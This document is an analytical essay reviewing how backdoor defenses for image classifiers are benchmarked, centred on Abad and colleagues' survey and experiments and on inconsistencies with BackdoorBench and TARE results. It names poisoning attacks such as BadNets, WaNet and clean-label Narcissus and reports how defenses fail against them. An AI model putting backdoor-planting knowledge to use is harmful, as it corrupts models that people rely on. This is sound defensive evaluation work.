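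Wu and colleagues explain that more poison makes the difference between poisoned and clean examples easier to detect. The reason may be simpler in this attack. A clean-label attacker alters only images of the target class, so a 10% poisoning rate uses up all 5,000 of CIFAR-10's training images in that class. Training then does little to teach the network what the class looks like without the trigger. This would fit another of their measurements, in which the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images at the 5% rate but only 92% at the 10% rate. The order of defenses in a table can therefore depend on the poisoning rate.

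### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) wrote the broadest review of how researchers test defenses, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They read 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and then ran some of the defenses themselves.

Nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and 33% during training. Defenses that act before training, or that combine stages, make up less than 5%. Many defenses require auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Many also assume access to clean training data, and defenses that act before training often rely on examples known to be poisoned.

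More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The paper's conclusion gives the 73% figure as the share tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that most papers use three datasets.

About 58% of the papers test an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and tries to evade it. The share is about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The paper's introduction says such tests almost never happen, which its own count contradicts. The count doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

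Many papers also omit basic results. Only about 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate DER. About 5% report how long the defense takes to run. Most don't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor.

### More than 3,000 runs

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses, as stated in their abstract. Other passages in the paper give the number as 15, and the table of selected defenses has 15 rows, but I-BAU and BAN share a row. Two of the defenses act before training, six during training and eight after it. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN appear only in a separate detection test, which leaves 13 for the main comparison.

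The experiments cover three datasets: MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained three convolutional designs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used five attacks:

- BadNets, with a small patch
- Blended, with a transparent overlay
- WaNet, which warps the image
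- AdvDoor, which adds one adversarial pattern to every image
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack

The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus 0% to measure what each defense does without an attack. All the defenses used the default settings in their official code. The successful runs in the main comparison took more than 170 days of computing.

### Results by dataset and network design

No defense did well on all three datasets. On MNIST, PDB did best. It plants its own defensive backdoor during training, and it kept accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD had the best overall results, with an ASR of about 25% on the convolutional networks and accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s.

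On ImageNet, PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit, and NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, worked there. It kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% and the ASR at or below about 1%. But it left only 9% to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is usually considered the easier dataset. Its default settings may suit ImageNet but not CIFAR-100.

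The ASR means little once a defense has destroyed a network's accuracy. NAD's average ASR on ImageNet was between 43% and 50% at every poisoning rate, including zero, when there was no backdoor. A network with 0.1% accuracy may be giving every image the same label. Its ASR would then be 100% if that label was the target and 0% otherwise, so an average near 50% would mean that about half of the networks gave every image the target label.

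Destroyed networks also distort Abad and colleagues' proposed measure of consistency. For each experiment, they calculate the average distance of a defense's ASR on each dataset from its mean across datasets. If the three values were 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean would be 30% and the score 20 points. The most consistent defenses by this measure were I-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to an easily replaced part of the network. On ImageNet, I-BAU left 1% to 2% accuracy, Trap and Replace left 12% to 15%, and PDB produced no result.

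The results also depended on the network architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with 63% accuracy, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defenses kept the convolutional networks accurate but greatly reduced the transformer's accuracy.

### Results by trigger and poisoning rate

The type of trigger hardly mattered on MNIST, where NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of the patch, overlay and warping triggers to between 10% and 18%. It mattered more on CIFAR-100, where both methods could reduce the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less, but the clean-label attack was much harder to stop. Metasift and AIBD achieved a low ASR against the clean-label attack only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace offered a better compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and accuracy of about 53%. Incompatibility clustering,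 which filters the training data, failed even against the ordinary patch, leaving an ASR of 93.8%.

All the evidence on clean-label poisoning comes from CIFAR-100. On MNIST and ImageNet, Narcissus had an ASR below 2% even without a defense, so the defenses had no working attack to stop.

The next table gives CIFAR-100 averages over attacks and network designs. For comparison, the networks averaged 79.9% accuracy with no attack and no defense.

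| Defense | Stage | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 0.5% poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | Accuracy, 20% poison | ASR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility clustering | Before training | 69.2% | 69.2% | 55.9% | 63.9% | 95.1% |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 68.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 69.1% | 53.6% | 41.4% | 46.5% | 95.3% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 64.6% | 34.3% | 60.5% | 20.7% |
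| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.3% | 55.2% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% |
| CBD | During training | 44.1% | 48.0% | 30.4% | 40.6% | 37.8% |
| Reback | During training | 28.9% | 38.8% | 38.4% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 62.1% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 39.4% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 26.2% |
| AIBD | After training | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.1% |
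| BadExpert (input filter) | After training | 82.4% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 80.1% | 98.7% |
| SCALE-UP (input filter) | After training | 62.4% | 62.2% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 84.3% |

The 0.5% and 20% poison columns cover different attacks, which matters because NAD, PDB and Trap and Replace appear to do better at 20%. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can poison only one class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100, and the averages at higher rates exclude it. The remaining attacks are the ones that NAD and PDB handle best.

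The attacks also differed in strength before any defense was applied. On CIFAR-100, the patch had an average ASR of 98%, and the warping trigger had an average of 43%. An ASR of 25% after a defense therefore doesn't mean the defense stopped three quarters of the attacks.

Spectral Signatures requires poisoned images to make up less than half of the target class, and most of these tests break that requirement. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so when a dirty-label attack poisons 0.5% of the dataset, the 250 poisoned images make up about a third of the target class. At 1%, the class has about as many poisoned images as clean ones, and at 20% it has 10,000 poisoned images and roughly 400 clean ones. On ImageNet, even a 0.5% rate gives the target class several times more poisoned images than clean ones. The method's poor results show that it is a bad choice for such datasets, but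 they don't contradict its success against small amounts of poison in CIFAR-10.

Abad and colleagues repeated one setting (a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% rate) ten times to check how much results vary by chance. Accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half. Small differences in ASR between rows of the table may therefore be due to chance.

### The detection test

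Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN judge whether a model is backdoored, so Abad and colleagues tested them separately. In each setting, they poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector identified. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several network designs but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. They did slightly better on ResNet-18, from the design family most papers use, than on the other designs. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code.

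The paper reports no false alarm rates for this test, and a detector that flagged every model would score perfectly on ten poisoned ones. The omission matters particularly for UNICORN, which flagged a third of the clean models in the BAN paper's experiments.

### No single threat model

Abad and colleagues state that each defense keeps its own assumptions and that "we do not follow a specific threat model in our experiments." This is a reasonable way to test published code. They kept the default settings because they considered them the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are.

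The results therefore show how the released code behaves when someone runs it unchanged on new data. They are very useful to a company that plans to do that, and they show, for example, that several methods fail on ImageNet or take too long. The default settings may be largely responsible for the poor results. On CIFAR-100 without an attack, average accuracy after I-BAU was 40 points below that of undefended networks, whereas in the *TARE* experiments I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 networks by 5.7 points.

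The rankings compare methods that need different resources, so they can't show which would do best with the same ones. PDB needs the training data and control of training, NAD needs a finished network and clean images, and SCALE-UP needs only query access. Without an attack, networks defended with PDB were 3.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than those repaired with NAD, but a company that downloaded its model can't use PDB. SCALE-UP scored lower, but a customer who can only query the model can't use either of the others. The rankings also mix two aims. Repair methods try to remove the backdoor, while SCALE-UP leaves it in place and rejects suspicious images, so its accuracy depends on how the test counts those rejections.

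In their guidelines, Abad and colleagues recommend comparing a new defense with others that have a similar threat model or objective. Readers can partly do this by comparing rows within one stage of the table, although defenses in the same stage may require different resources. NAD and I-BAU, for example, both repair a finished network with clean images. On CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poison, NAD kept far more accuracy, while I-BAU left a somewhat lower ASR.

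### One method under several labels

Defenses are hard to sort by stage because researchers classify the same methods differently. The next table compares the stages assigned to three methods in the two studies and in BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses*, a list of the defenses in another software toolkit.

| Method | Abad and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | BackdoorMBTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | During training | After training, with the poisoned dataset | Not listed |
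| Anti-Backdoor Learning | During training | During training, with the poisoned dataset | During training, with a backdoored model and the poisoned dataset |
| Fine-pruning | Not tested | After training, with clean data and the poisoned dataset | After training, with a backdoored model and clean data |

Spectral Signatures trains one network to find the poisoned examples and a second on the cleaned data. The defense acts after training if we consider the first network, and during training if we consider the second. Both descriptions are defensible, but "after training" suggests that the defender has only a model, while Spectral Signatures requires the whole suspect dataset and the ability to train on it.

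Every source places Anti-Backdoor Learning at the same stage, but the listed inputs differ. The method trains its own network from the start, so a defender doesn't need a backdoored model. BackdoorMBTI's entry may describe what the software loads rather than what a defender must have.

The disagreement about fine-pruning matters more. The original method needs a trained network and clean images, which matches BackdoorMBTI's entry. BackdoorBench's table instead lists clean data and the poisoned dataset, although the same paper describes fine-pruning as fine-tuning on a small clean subset. An earlier version of the paper, which covers 27 defenses instead of 32, has the same entry. A reader who relied on this entry would conclude that people who download a model can't use fine-pruning, even though they are among those it suits best.

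Other entries have similar problems. Abad and colleagues classify SCALE-UP as a post-training defense, while BackdoorBench puts it in a separate "inference" stage. BackdoorMBTI lists a backdoored model as the only input for Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), but the defender also needs clean data and, in the original experiments, trained thousands of reference models. A stage or a short list of inputs is therefore not enough to identify a defender setting, and readers need to check the method's steps.

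### Anti-Backdoor Learning without an attack

Studies also disagree on how Anti-Backdoor Learning affects accuracy when the data isn't poisoned. Abad and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.7% on ImageNet with no attack. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 33.2 points on clean CIFAR-10 networks.

Abad and colleagues report accuracy after the defense but not how much it changed. Their separate table of undefended networks allows a rough comparison. Without an attack or a defense, the four network designs average 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet, almost exactly the same as with Anti-Backdoor Learning. The method therefore seems not to have reduced accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it destroyed the accuracy of most networks.

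Abad and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings, while Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's version. The datasets and most of the network designs also differed, and most of Abad and colleagues' results come from single runs. Most of Xu and colleagues' "clean" training sets contained ten poisoned images, which are too few to explain a loss of 33 points.

The results at low poisoning rates suggest another explanation. On ImageNet, accuracy after Anti-Backdoor Learning dropped from 69.7% with no attack to 0.2% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, even though the two training sets are almost identical. If the method isolates 1% of the data, as in the original paper, at least half of the isolated images are clean at the 0.5% rate, and all of them are clean when there is no attack. Unlearning should therefore damage ordinary accuracy in both cases. The unlearning step may not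 have run, or may have had no effect, when there was no poison. Alternatively, unlearning triggered images may be particularly harmful under the default settings.

The published figures can't settle this, so the no-attack result of Abad and colleagues is weak evidence that Anti-Backdoor Learning is safe on clean data. The *TARE* result is stronger evidence about the version in BackdoorBench, because Xu and colleagues measured each network before and after the defense and repeated the test many times. A team that tests its own version on clean data should also check that the unlearning step takes place.

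### When two published results are comparable

Two results can show which defense is better only if they meet four conditions:

- **The same aim.** Both defenses detect backdoored models, for example, or both remove backdoors.
- **The same resources.** Both defenders have the same access to the model and the same kind and amount of data. The source of the data matters too. Song and colleagues cite research in which repair worked much better or worse depending on where the clean images came from.
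- **The same attacker.** The triggers, poisoning rates, datasets and network designs match, and the attacks are equally strong before the defense. If one attacker knows the defense, so does the other.
- **The same information for tuning.** Nobody chooses settings by looking at the ASR if a real defender could not measure it.

Xu and colleagues extracted the accuracy loss that the papers introducing NAD and ANP each report for their own method. The loss is 2.66 points for NAD and 1.47 points for ANP, so ANP appears to reduce accuracy less.

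NAD and ANP both remove a backdoor from a finished network, but the NAD figure is for a defender with clean images equal to 5% of the training set, while the ANP figure is for one with 1%. Both papers also include results for other amounts, so a reader could look for one that they share. The smaller amount does not necessarily make ANP's result more impressive because, as with fine-pruning, less clean data does not always mean a larger accuracy loss.

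The two papers' averages are not directly comparable, because the attacker is the same only where both papers tested the same attack on the same kind of network. It is also doubtful that a defender would have the information used to tune ANP and NAD. Wu and Wang checked ANP's threshold against backdoors they had planted. NAD has a setting for how strongly the repaired network must imitate a fine-tuned copy. In BackdoorBench, a high value greatly reduced accuracy, while a low value left the blended trigger working. A defender can measure the drop in accuracy but not whether the trigger still works.

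The headline figures therefore meet one of the four conditions. BackdoorBench meets the first three because it gives both methods the same backdoored networks and the same share of clean images. In the *TARE* runs on CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trigger, ANP reduced accuracy about three times as much as NAD did, which reverses the order in the original papers. Both methods removed the backdoor in every run.

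The fourth condition still fails because of how the benchmark chooses ANP's threshold. Correcting this would probably not restore ANP's lead, because ANP did more damage to clean networks when its threshold was set by a rule that a defender could follow. With a patch trigger and 2,500 clean images, NAD does less damage than ANP under the benchmark's settings. This may not hold for other triggers, and NAD almost never removed several of them.
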